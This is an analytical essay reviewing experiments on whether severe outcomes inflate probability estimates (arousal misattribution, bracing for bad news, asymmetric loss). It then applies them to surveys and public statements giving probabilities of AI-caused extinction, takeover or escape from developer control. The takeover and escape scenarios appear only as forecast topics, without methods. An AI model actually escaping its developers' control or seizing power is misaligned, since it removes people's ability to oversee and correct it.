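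De Molière's thesis, from the year before, reports four experiments that failed to reproduce Vosgerau's results. These experiments and the published replications come from the same research programme and probably overlap, so they shouldn't count as two separate failures. A replication atlas kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists the 2016 article as the only replication of Vosgerau's paper.

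It would be better if a second laboratory were involved, particularly because Harris had already argued that asymmetric loss explains the severity effect. Researchers who favour a rival theory may be less patient in getting a delicate procedure to work. But they are also the most likely to check, and the original findings came from a single author with a theory to support. There is one set of positive results and one set of failures, and the direct replications and the pooled analysis make the evidence, on balance, weigh against the hypothesis.

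Misattribution has been hard to reproduce in at least one other area. *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors* reports a failed attempt to replicate Inzlicht and Al-Khindi's finding that misattributed anxiety altered a brain response that follows mistakes. This brain response is very different from a probability estimate, so the failure is only a reason to be wary of assuming that misattribution is easy to produce.

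### Looking for signs of it in the body

De Molière also looked for the bodily signals that people are thought to misread. If the severity effect depends on noticing a racing heart, it should vary with how well people notice such signals. In two experiments, it varied with how aware of their bodies people said they were. But when De Molière measured bodily awareness objectively, it made no detectable difference.

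People are often poor judges of their own abilities, so the objective measure is a better test of whether they pick up the signals. Someone who claims on the questionnaire to notice every flutter may be a worrier, and worriers might react more strongly to a frightening story for reasons unrelated to their heartbeat. De Molière treats the questionnaire result as preliminary.

It isn't clear, however, that the hypothesis makes a firm prediction here. A person has to notice a feeling to misread it, which suggests a larger effect among people with good bodily awareness. But those people might also be better at working out why their heart is racing, and so less likely to blame the wrong thing. The two tendencies could cancel out, so the lack of a link with objective awareness is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than the failed replications are.

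De Molière also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly and so records arousal without relying on what they say. The explanation requires that the severe version of a story increase arousal and that this extra arousal account for the higher estimates. The measurements didn't support this. Skin conductance can miss mild arousal and respond to things unrelated to the story, but the lack of support still counts against the explanation.

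### Other results that don't fit

Harris's experiments on good outcomes also count against the hypothesis. People didn't give higher estimates when the outcome was a Rolex, a cure for cancer or a free Mars bar. Asymmetric loss is compatible with these results because the stories involved no decision, but arousal doesn't require one. The severity effect itself comes largely from short stories about imaginary people. If those can arouse readers enough to shift an estimate, a cure for cancer should have some effect too, even if a defender is right that an imaginary Rolex or a Mars bar excites almost no one.

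The hypothesis also does not obviously explain why people give higher estimates when the farmer can still build a fence. One finding does fit it fairly well. In the game where drawing a red counter could cost a player £5, people who stood to lose their own money gave higher estimates than people judging someone else's chances. Loewenstein and colleagues describe evidence that people feel more strongly about a risk when they imagine facing it themselves. They asked 115 students to picture riding in a taxi with a drunk driver, and the students rated their own worry at 3.71 out of 5 but expected the average student's to be 3.16. A personal loss should therefore be more arousing than a stranger's. However, the same experiment with the counters found no overall effect of making the red counter costly, which counts against the hypothesis.

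### Feelings can still influence judgments of risk

Feelings may still influence how people judge risks, because the failed replications concern only one way this could happen, in which people mistake arousal from a stake for a sign of likelihood. A frightened person might instead remember more accidents, or interpret an ambiguous noise as a burglar. Loewenstein and colleagues cite several studies in which anxious people tended to see ambiguous situations as threatening. In those cases the feeling changes the evidence the person considers, which can happen even when they know why they feel anxious.

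*Risk as Feelings* makes the broader claim that feelings about a risk can differ from a person's assessment of it and still drive behaviour. Many people are afraid of flying although they know that a crash is very unlikely, and feel little fear in a car, where an accident is more likely. People with phobias typically know that there is little or nothing to fear. If arousal automatically raised credence, terrified passengers should think that the plane will probably crash. Many don't, which suggests that people can keep a strong feeling out of their probability estimates, at least when they have good information about the risk.

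A card game devised by Damasio's research group shows how a feeling can affect choices without changing what people know. Players could draw from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but contained occasional losses so large that the decks lost money overall, while the other two paid $50. After healthy players had played for a while, their skin conductance jumped just before they chose a card from a $100 deck. Players with damage to the front of the brain showed no such jump, returned to the $100 decks sooner after a loss and often went bankrupt, although they reportedly understood the game and wanted to win.

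The healthy players' arousal was a useful warning because it reflected what had happened when they drew from those decks before, so relying on a bodily reaction can be reasonable. But according to Loewenstein and colleagues, feelings are largely insensitive to probability and respond more to factors such as how vividly a person can imagine the outcome. Someone who judged likelihood by such a feeling would be about as alarmed by a one-in-a-thousand chance as by a one-in-ten chance, and would overestimate the smaller chance by a much larger factor.

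Some evidence also suggests that arousal can distort estimates of a quantity. Storbeck and Stefanucci (2014), in *Conditions under which Arousal Does and Does Not Elevate Height Estimates*, found that aroused people overestimated heights compared with a neutral group, even when the arousing pictures had nothing to do with heights. This happened after a brief delay but not a long one, and only when people looked down from above, where they could fall, not when they looked up from below. Because the direction mattered, arousal doesn't seem to simply inflate every estimate. The danger of the situation seems to affect how people interpret their arousal, which is closer to fear than to the neutral excitement in Vosgerau's theory.

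Arousal doesn't consistently make people cautious, either. *Emotion and Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* compares lotteries with known odds and lotteries in which the chance of winning is ambiguous. Greater arousal was associated with less gambling when the odds were known and the lottery was very risky, but with more gambling when the odds were ambiguous. The second result could mean that excited people thought they were more likely to win, or just that they were keener to play. We can't tell which from their choices alone.

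### Arousal and seeing what one wants to see

*Pupil-Linked Arousal Biases Evidence Accumulation Toward Desirable Percepts During Perceptual Decision-Making* (Leong, Dziembaj and D'Esposito, 2021) provides the clearest case of arousal going together with optimism. Its 38 participants saw pictures that blended a face with a scene, and earned 5 cents each time they correctly said which was stronger. The pictures came in blocks of 25. Before some blocks, participants learned that they would get $3 if the block contained more faces, and before others, if it contained more scenes. The bonus depended on the pictures, not the answers, so the best strategy was to ignore it.

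People still leaned towards the category that would pay them. If someone would otherwise have been equally likely to give either answer, the bonus raised the chance of the profitable answer to about 54% for faces and 56% for scenes. Leong and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen with arousal. Pupils widened more in the last second before an answer that matched the bonus than before one that went against it, and answers were less accurate when pupils had widened more.

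To find out where the bias arose, they used a model in which a person adds up noisy visual evidence until the total reaches one of two thresholds. A person can be biased by starting nearer one threshold or by accumulating evidence faster in one direction. The bonus had both effects, and the researchers' analysis linked arousal to the second. The arousal-linked bias would then be more than a last-moment preference for the profitable answer, although the participants chose between two categories and did not state probabilities.

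The experiment didn't manipulate arousal, so it can't show that arousal caused the bias. People might instead have become aroused because they saw what they hoped to see. The timing also fits Vosgerau's account poorly. In blocks with a bonus, pupils were slightly wider before the picture appeared, as they should be if a stake causes arousal, though the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. But pupil width at that point didn't predict biased answers; only further widening while people were deciding did.

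Even so, the lean towards the profitable category doesn't contradict the stake-likelihood hypothesis, because the instructions drew attention to that category and Vosgerau expects people who focus on success to be optimistic. Telling participants that they would lose $3 if the block contained more faces would distinguish misattributed arousal from wishful thinking. Misattributed arousal should make people see more faces, because they are worried about faces, while wishful thinking should make them see fewer. In very similar experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, people were worse at recognising patterns associated with a shock or a loss of money.

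## Whether people brace for bad news

Bracing makes sense because bad news hurts more when it comes as a surprise. A student who expects a mark of 80 and gets 65 feels worse than one who expected 65, and could have reduced the disappointment by lowering that expectation before the marks came out.

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, bracing means raising one's estimate of the probability of the bad result. If the hurt is proportional to the surprise, a patient who put the chance of a positive test at 40% rather than 20% would be hurt a quarter less by testing positive, because the estimate would be off by 60 percentage points instead of 80. If worse news gives people more reason to reduce the hurt, they will give worse outcomes higher probabilities.

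People should put off bracing for bad news until the news is close, since hope keeps them going in the meantime. *The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism* (2010) gives this some support. Among students who did equally well on an exam, those who had predicted higher scores felt worse after learning their results. They hadn't felt any better just beforehand, so they would have lost little by giving up their optimism at the last minute.

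### Other reasons for expecting the worst

Some people expect the worst in order to prevent it, a habit that psychologists call defensive pessimism. Norem (2008) describes it as a strategy that stops anxiety from getting in the way of people's goals. For example, a capable student predicts failure, worries about it and therefore studies harder. Defensive pessimism helps most while there is still work to do, whereas bracing is still useful after the exam, while the student waits for the marks.

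Other people make gloomy predictions, which they may not believe, to avoid tempting fate. In *Forsaking Optimism*, Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd count both defensive pessimism and this superstition as kinds of bracing, but neither works by softening disappointment.

People also lower their expectations because they have learned something. In a 1996 study, university students predicted the starting salary of their first job after graduation at the start of the spring term and again at the end. Only the final-year students lowered their predictions. The University of Florida's press release *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst* (1996) presented this as bracing. Ten years later, Carroll and colleagues, including one of the original researchers, thought these students had probably just learned more about salaries from looking for work. The lowered predictions were also more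 accurate.

The same doubt applies to a study of a Californian vote on legalising cannabis. According to *Causes and Consequences of Expectation Trajectories*, well-informed voters tended to become less confident that the measure would pass as the vote approached. They may have been bracing for bad news, but well-informed voters are also the most likely to have read the polls.

### Lost optimism and overestimation

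An exam study by Shepperd, Ouellette and Fernandez (1996) makes new information a less likely explanation. Students predicted their score four times. Weeks before the exam, they were too optimistic. After taking it, and again shortly before the professor returned the papers, they were roughly accurate. As the professor called out names and handed back the exams, they predicted lower scores than they had received. They could hardly have learned anything about their performance in those last minutes.

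The students' predicted scores first fell from too high to about right, which was a loss of optimism. Only the last fall made their predictions too pessimistic. Many bracing studies show that people become less hopeful, but don't show that they end up overestimating the danger.

Losing optimism can still produce a severity effect. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of having each of two diseases, one mild and one severe. Someone might estimate 10% for the mild disease, out of ordinary optimism, and 20% for the severe one. The estimate for the severe disease is higher, but it is also correct, so lowering it to remove the influence of severity would make it less accurate.

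When researchers compare people's estimates of their own risk with their estimates of the average person's risk, a change in either estimate can close the gap. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd conclude in a review that severity and approaching feedback appear mainly to change people's estimates of their own risk. This is consistent with bracing for bad news, but people who think their risk is average may still be overestimating it, underestimating it or judging it correctly.

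### A medical test with results in a few moments

Taylor and Shepperd (1998) came closest to testing whether bracing causes a severity effect. They told participants about an invented enzyme deficiency, said that 20% of students test positive for it, and described its consequences as either severe or mild. Only some participants expected to be tested. Those participants first heard that their results would take three to four weeks, then learned near the end of the session that the results would arrive in a few moments.

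People were most pessimistic when they were about to get results for the severe condition. Carroll and colleagues report that only participants who expected a test gave estimates significantly above 20%, and that these estimates rose further over time. In *Do People Brace Sensibly?*, Sweeny and Shepperd (2007) report that the overestimation appeared only when the consequences were serious, so this was more than lost optimism.

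Asymmetric loss doesn't explain the timing well. A patient who has to wait a month for a result might see a doctor or change their plans because of their own estimate, but one who will have the result in a few moments has no time or reason to act on an estimate. A wrong estimate should therefore do less harm as the result approaches, yet participants' estimates rose. Anxiety is harder to rule out, because more anxious participants also thought they were more likely to test positive.

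In another experiment with an invented enzyme deficiency, everyone was told that they had tested positive and therefore had a 50% chance of serious medical problems. People who believed that medication could control the problems thought they were less likely to develop them than people who believed that nothing could. In Harris's orchard studies, by contrast, estimates were higher when the farmer could still act. The medical result is less clear, though, because a drug that controls a problem may also give people a good reason to think they won't develop it.

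### An unexpected bill

In *Bracing for Loss*, Shepperd, Findley-Klein and colleagues (2000) used money instead of illness. They told 78 students that a mistake by the university had affected 25% of the student body. Half heard that the affected students would get a $78 bill in three weeks, and half heard that those students would get a $78 refund. The researchers also asked how tight each student's budget was, because they assumed that the same bill is worse news for a poorer student.

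Poorer students thought a bill was more likely than richer students did, but the two groups gave similar estimates for a refund, close to 25%. The refund result counts against Vosgerau's hypothesis, because a student who is short of money has a stake in a refund too. This experiment provided weak evidence that poorer students overestimated the chance of a bill, as their average estimate was only marginally above 25%.

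It was stronger in two later experiments. In one, with 35 students, the poorer half put their chance of getting a bill at 39% on average and the richer half at 20%. In the other, with 140 students, poorer students were pessimistic about their own chances but no more pessimistic than richer students about a friend's. Reminding students of past financial losses made no difference, so the news of a bill didn't seem to make them pessimistic simply by bringing back bad memories.

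However, these students may have had better reasons for pessimism. About two months before the larger experiment, the university really had overpaid several hundred students on financial aid and then taken it back. Poorer students also gave higher estimates for the typical student on financial aid, which looks more like an effect of experience than of bracing. When 41 students who had said more than 25% chose a reason from a list, 17 picked bracing and 14 picked the university's past mistakes with their bills.

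Shepperd and colleagues found that students' experience of billing problems didn't fully account for the difference between richer and poorer students, but a three-question measure of bracing did. However, two of those questions asked how much students were thinking about future bills and the difficulties this one would cause, which poorer students would think about whether or not they were bracing.

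Asymmetric loss could also explain the results. Shepperd and colleagues describe the bill as beyond the students' control. Students couldn't cancel it, but those who expected it could spend less for three weeks. Failing to save would hurt a poor student more than a rich one, and students wouldn't need to save for a friend's bill.

### Rare and common bad news

Sweeny and Shepperd asked whether people brace more when the bad outcome is rare. They gave 77 students a reasoning test and told them that either 18% or 82% of people fail it. Some then saw a sealed envelope that supposedly contained their result. Others heard that a computer fault meant they would never find out. Everyone estimated their own chance of failing.

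| | No result expected | Result about to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 18% of people fail | 26% | 42% |
| 82% of people fail | 53% | 69% |

In the table, the envelope raised the average estimate by about 16 points both when failure was rare and when it was common, so bracing may have been equally strong in both cases. Sweeny and Shepperd conclude instead that people brace for rare events but not for common ones, because the estimates were too high when failure was rare and too low when it was common. But the starting points differed, and people tend to overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones even when they have nothing to brace for. When failure was common, bracing may only have reduced their optimism.

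A second experiment used an extremely difficult test. Students who had heard that only 18% fail put their own chance of failing at 68%, compared with 24.5% for an easier test. This large overestimate isn't clearly bracing, because a very hard test gives students a reason to expect to fail, at least if they forget that everyone else found it hard too.

Sweeny and Shepperd used the billing error again to test the drift towards the middle. When students heard that 20% of the student body would soon get a $178 bill, they put their own chance of getting one at 35% on average. In a follow-up, the error had happened five years earlier, and students estimated the chance that someone enrolled at the time had received a bill. Their estimates averaged 18.6%, and poorer students no longer gave higher ones.

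This supports the idea that people brace only for their own bad news. It doesn't completely rule out drift as an explanation, because people with no stake in the answer could have repeated the 20% they had just read. When the figure was 80%, their estimates drifted down to 66%.

### How common bracing is

Both optimists and pessimists seem to brace for bad news. *Even Optimists Get the Blues*, by Sweeny and Falkenstein, reports nine studies. Jarrett (2017), in *As news approaches, even optimists brace for the worst*, considers two with law students among the most compelling. The law students predicted their results on the bar exam (the test for becoming a lawyer) one month and then one day before the results came out. In other studies, undergraduates predicted their test scores or how attractive other students would find them, and expected to find out either immediately or never.

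Optimists had higher expectations throughout, but lowered them as much as pessimists did. The bar exam studies are more convincing because the news was real and important. Jarrett questions how realistic it is to compare people who will get their results immediately with people who never will.

In ordinary life, people's predictions can fall quite little as news approaches. Researchers followed 625 university chemistry students through several exams in 2019 and 2020. They asked the students by text message to predict their grade soon after each exam and again just before they saw it, two to four days later. Of 2,695 pairs of predictions, the second was the same as the first in 45%, lower in 43% and higher in 12%. On average, predictions fell by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale.

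Students lowered their predictions most when their previous grade had been worse than they expected. They could have been bracing for another disappointment, or sensibly correcting for overconfidence. They could also have lowered their predictions after comparing answers with classmates. The researchers doubt this because new information should raise some predictions and lower others. But if students started out too hopeful, accurate information would mostly have lowered their predictions.

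Lowering a prediction seemed to help a little. In the first hour after seeing a disappointing grade, students who had lowered their prediction felt less bad than students who had raised it, if the grade was no more than 11 points below their original prediction. Lowering it made no clear difference after bigger disappointments, and 8 to 12 hours later the benefit had disappeared regardless of how disappointing the grade was. Bracing may therefore be least helpful after the worst news, though people may not know this when they brace.

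### Whether the belief really changes

The chemistry students' relief is some evidence that their beliefs had changed, since lowering a prediction only for show wouldn't soften disappointment. The evidence is weak because the students weren't randomly assigned to lower or raise their predictions, and those who raised them may have differed in other ways.

People can also lower a public prediction to manage how they look to others. Sweeny and Falkenstein note that last-minute pessimism makes people less likely to look foolish, particularly if they tell others about it. In most of these experiments, somebody else would see both the prediction and the result, so students had a reason to sound modest. Comparing private predictions with public ones would help show how much this matters.

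Carroll and colleagues suggest a possibility between belief distortion and response bias. A student may expect a score between 70 and 83 and give 78 as their best guess. As the result approaches, they may choose a lower number from the same range. If the range and the likelihood of each score in it stay the same, the student's credence hasn't changed, and the lower number is much like a loss-adjusted report. The shift might still lessen the disappointment of a bad result if the student spends the last few minutes thinking about a score of 70.

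Carroll and colleagues also mention a man whose wife had disappeared in an avalanche in Pakistan. He told reporters that he hadn't given up hope but was steeling himself for the worst. Perhaps people can prepare themselves emotionally for an outcome without thinking it any more likely.

The best evidence that beliefs change comes from a coffee experiment in *Anxiety and Outcome Predictions*, by Shepperd, Grace and colleagues. Students drank a cup of decaffeinated coffee and took a 40-question verbal test. The experimenters then told half of them that the coffee was highly caffeinated and might cause trembling, a fluttering heart and slight anxiety, and told the rest that it was decaffeinated. Some students expected to get their score during the session and others three days later. The analysis included 101 people.

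Students who knew the coffee was decaffeinated overestimated their score when the result was three days away, but not when it was about to arrive. Those who could blame their nerves on caffeine stayed optimistic in both cases. This suggests that people normally treat anxiety as a sign that they have done badly, which would be belief distortion.

The result counts against the idea that people lower their expectations on purpose. Students who blamed the coffee were just as close to a possible disappointment and had the same reason to protect themselves, yet they didn't lower their predictions. The result doesn't support Vosgerau's hypothesis either. If any kind of arousal made the outcome people were thinking about seem more likely, nervous students who were thinking about a good score should have become more hopeful. The experiment fits the simpler idea that anxiety makes people pessimistic,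 but it shows only a loss of optimism, since even the students with no caffeine to blame didn't predict scores that were clearly too low.

Shepperd and colleagues asked other students why they had lowered a prediction as exams were being returned. Of the 96 who gave a usable answer, 37% said they wanted to avoid disappointment and 26% mentioned anxiety or insecurity. People can be wrong about their own motives, but both processes may well occur.

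### Why bracing can't explain the orchard results

People seem to brace when the news matters to them personally, when it could be seriously bad, and when they will hear it soon. The orchard experiments varied how bad the outcome was, but the outcome did not affect participants personally. They also never found out which apple the farmer's daughter picked, so they had no disappointment to prepare for.

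Even if readers cared about the fictional girl, they probably didn't brace for bad news on her behalf, because people don't seem to brace even for close friends. Carroll and colleagues describe preliminary work in which people stayed optimistic about a close friend's results even when the news was about to arrive, and felt little disappointment at a friend's bad news whether or not they had expected it. This evidence also makes it hard to argue that people brace out of habit when they have nothing to lose, because the habit should then extend to their friends.

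Bracing could explain why people in the counter-drawing game gave higher estimates when the £5 at stake was their own, since the loss was personal and the draw was coming, although the loss was not a severe one.

The wishful thinking that Engelmann and colleagues found is a bigger problem for the idea that people brace for bad news. Their participants faced a shock or a loss themselves, which should have given them good reason to brace, yet they tended to avoid the threatening answer, even when they had plenty of time to decide.

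## What each explanation implies for stated AI risk probabilities

People state probabilities for an AI catastrophe mainly in anonymous surveys, forecasting panels and public statements. Few outcomes are worse than human extinction, so if severity inflates estimates, it may well inflate these. However, the explanations differ on which figures are suspect, and asymmetric loss implies that some of them may be too low.

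### Current figures

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the newest published round, in which 2,778 researchers took part in 2023. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median answer was 5%, and some very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions of the question had a median of 5%, and the other had a median of 10%.

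The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

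Participants in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the probability of a catastrophe of the same size, but the question didn't specify how fast AI would progress. The median estimate was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

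In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would be in charge and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A week later, speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

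These numbers concern different events and periods, so we can't compare them directly. Most people might survive a takeover, for example, and humans might still be in charge after a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures for well-known people, from under 0.01% for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It gives 46% for Christiano. Without knowing what that figure refers to, we can't tell whether it conflicts with the 10% he gave for the next year.

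Stated probabilities also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event, gave an average answer of 50.5%. People who attend an event about AI extinction are presumably more worried about it than most.

The format of a question can affect stated probabilities even more than severity does. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median was 1 in 15 million. These answers differ by a factor of 750,000 for the same outcome, far more than any severity effect in the experiments. Experts are probably more consistent, but a figure from a single question calls for some caution even before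 considering bias.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

If people are guarding against the worse mistake, they should give higher probabilities when someone may act on their answer and missing the danger would be worse than a false alarm. Most people who are worried about AI think action is still possible. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, but argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

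Christiano's figure, for example, could prompt action. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. Someone who hears 10% is more likely to support this than someone who hears 1%. That is no reason to think he adjusted the figure, since anyone who sincerely believed 10% would say the same thing and want the same pause.

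Control also affects stated probabilities for a reason unrelated to bias. In the orchard, a fence would not change the chance that a randomly picked apple was poisonous. A pause in AI development could change the chance of a takeover, so someone who expects warnings to work should give a lower estimate. According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), that figure is conditional on the companies taking no proactive steps, so a listener who disagrees about what the companies will do can still use it.

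A speaker may also have reasons to state a lower probability than they believe. A researcher who warns of a disaster that doesn't happen may lose credibility, funding or friends at work. An executive who gives a high figure may invite regulation, or awkward questions about why the company is building AI. If a false alarm is twice as bad for the speaker as a miss, then under the odds model used earlier the stated odds are half the believed odds, so a speaker who believes the probability is 20% states about 11%.

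A forecaster who gives a low probability of a flood may have to face the people whose homes it destroyed. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to blame a forecaster who gave that a low probability, but one who gave a high probability can be mocked if nothing happens. Someone who cares only about their reputation therefore has a reason to state a probability below their credence. A forecaster who also cares about humanity has an opposing reason to state a higher one, if that would make people more careful.

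Concern for reputation should also lower short-term estimates more than long-term ones. By Christiano's estimate, there is about a 90% chance that no takeover will happen within the year. If none does, some people will call the warning a false alarm, even though an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. A forecast for 2100 carries little of this danger, because most of today's forecasters will be dead or retired by then.

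Some testimony suggests downward pressure on stated probabilities. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear (post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). This is one former employee's account, and he was trying to raise the alarm. He also felt the need to deny that the warnings were a marketing stunt, which points to an incentive to overstate risk, since a company can make its product sound impressive by describing it as dangerous.

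Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given both a high and a low figure. Bensinger and colleagues quote him saying that, if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. In April 2024, he told an audience that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. If he had added a safety margin to prompt action, the figure for governments would have been the higher one. He may have wanted to sound reasonable to officials, but the 10% also covers only 20 years, and an adviser might sensibly consider other experts' views.

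Anonymous surveys remove most of the reputational pressure. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of people working on AI risk, said its figures were notably higher than several estimates published under people's names, and suggested that publicity may lead to lower figures. The people and the questions also differed, so this is only weak evidence. A better test would be to ask the same researchers the same question twice, once anonymously and once for publication, with the order randomised for each person.

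Anonymity doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate risk in order to prompt action. AI Impacts' first survey became one of the most discussed papers of 2017, so researchers might expect high answers to make headlines. But one answer among more than a thousand barely moves the median, which gives an individual little reason to exaggerate.

Question wording can also affect survey estimates. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that AI Impacts writes its questions from the perspective of people who worry about existential risk. If he is right, the questions might raise estimates by drawing attention to catastrophe. This would be separate from the severity effect, because leading questions can raise estimates of mild outcomes too.

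Forecasting tournaments pay people for accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be scored soon enough to award prizes. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute instead rewarded people on long-term questions for predicting what other forecasters would say. This gives them little reason to add a safety margin, but it also discourages them from stating unusual views, whether high or low.

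### Excitement about good and bad futures

If people mistake arousal for a sign of likelihood, we would expect those thrilled by the idea of AI curing cancer to overestimate the chance that it will, just as we would expect those terrified of extinction to overestimate that risk. Anyone who dismisses warnings about AI for this reason would have to be equally suspicious of optimistic predictions.

In the AI Impacts survey, the responses look a little like this. About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. However, a calm person who was very unsure about the future would also take both extremes seriously. Respondents also had to divide 100% among the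 possible outcomes, so they could raise both extremes only by lowering the middle.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to ask its panel about the benefits of AI next. If panelists give high probabilities for both benefits and harms, that wouldn't be good evidence of misattributed arousal, because rapid AI progress could make both more likely.

Since attempts to replicate Vosgerau's findings failed, there is little reason to adjust any AI figure for misattributed arousal. Fear might still affect the figures in other ways, such as making frightening scenarios easier to remember. But the public, who have the least information about AI, aren't always the most alarmed. The panel also estimated the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

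### No news to brace for

Bracing is the least useful explanation for AI forecasts. People brace when they expect to hear bad news soon, but people making a forecast for 2100 won't soon learn whether it was right. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to feel the disappointment that bracing is meant to soften.

A takeover could disappoint people who survive it, and Christiano's estimate for the next year concerns an event much closer than 2100. But people don't expect to learn on any particular day whether a takeover has happened. The students in the bracing experiments were minutes or days from a result, or at most a few weeks from a bill.

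People might brace for smaller AI news with a known date, such as a new model's safety test results. If an engineer expects the results tomorrow, bracing might make them more pessimistic tonight. Their estimate should then rise before the results arrive, although they have learned nothing new, and drop back if the model passes. A rise in estimates over several years is much weaker evidence of bracing, because AI has improved greatly over the same period, which gives people good reason to change their minds.

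Some safety researchers may expect the worst because it makes them work harder. That would be defensive pessimism, which can occur even when people aren't expecting news soon. The bracing experiments don't show how much it would change a probability estimate.

### Working back from a stated 20%

Asymmetric loss is therefore the explanation that matters most for AI, and the odds model shows how much it could matter. If a speaker has multiplied the odds by a factor k, a reader can recover the speaker's credence by dividing the stated odds by k and converting the result to a probability. A stated 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If k is 5, the original odds were 0.05, which is a credence of 4.8%.

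The table does this for three stated estimates. A factor of one half represents a speaker who lowered the figure to avoid a false alarm.

| Stated estimate | k = ½ | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 5% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 20% | 11.1% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

A stated 20% could therefore correspond to quite different credences, but the larger factors far exceed typical experimental results. If severity moves an estimate from 50% to 55%, the odds rise from 1 to about 1.22. Dividing the odds of a stated 20% by 1.22 gives a credence of about 17%, a difference that doesn't matter for most purposes.

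Some of the experiments do imply larger factors. In the game with counters, the possible £5 loss multiplied the odds by about 1.4, so a stated 20% would correspond to a credence of about 15%. The sealed envelope roughly doubled the odds, whether failure was rare or common, but that experiment was about bracing, so we can learn little about AI from it.

No study has measured the factor for AI. Professional risk researchers may be less biased than volunteers reading about an orchard, or the much higher stakes may make them more biased. The factor could also vary between people and be below 1 for some. A reader who picks k = 10 because 20% sounds too high would only be replacing the forecaster's judgment with their own.

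An experiment could measure the severity effect. Researchers could tell one group of experts that a company's computers control a video game and another group that they control a city's water supply, then ask both groups how likely an AI system is to escape from its developer's control by 2030. If the security and the AI system were the same in both versions, a difference between the groups' answers would be a severity effect. The question should cover only the escape, because experts would reasonably assign different probabilities to a harmless escape and one that kills millions. Even this design would need care, because experts might assume that an AI system has more reason to escape when there is more for it to control.

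It would be harder to tell whether severity had changed the experts' beliefs or only their answers. A side bet works in the orchard, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. The usual way around this is to pay the pessimist now and have them repay more later if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, someone who believes in a 20% chance of extinction should be willing to take £100 now and repay up to £125. Someone who believes in a 4.8% chance should repay no more than £105. Over several decades, interest rates and doubts about whether the other person will ever pay would easily change these amounts by more than the £20 difference between them.

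If everyone has the same k, the correction can be applied directly to a survey's median, because it keeps people in the same order, but not to its mean. If nine people say 1% and one says 99%, the mean is 10.8%. Dividing the odds of that mean by 10 gives 1.2%, but correcting each person separately gives nine credences of 0.1% and one of about 91%, for a mean of 9.2%. Dividing the odds by 10 barely changes the credences of people who are nearly certain, so a survey mean that depends on a few of them can stay almost the same even after a very large correction.

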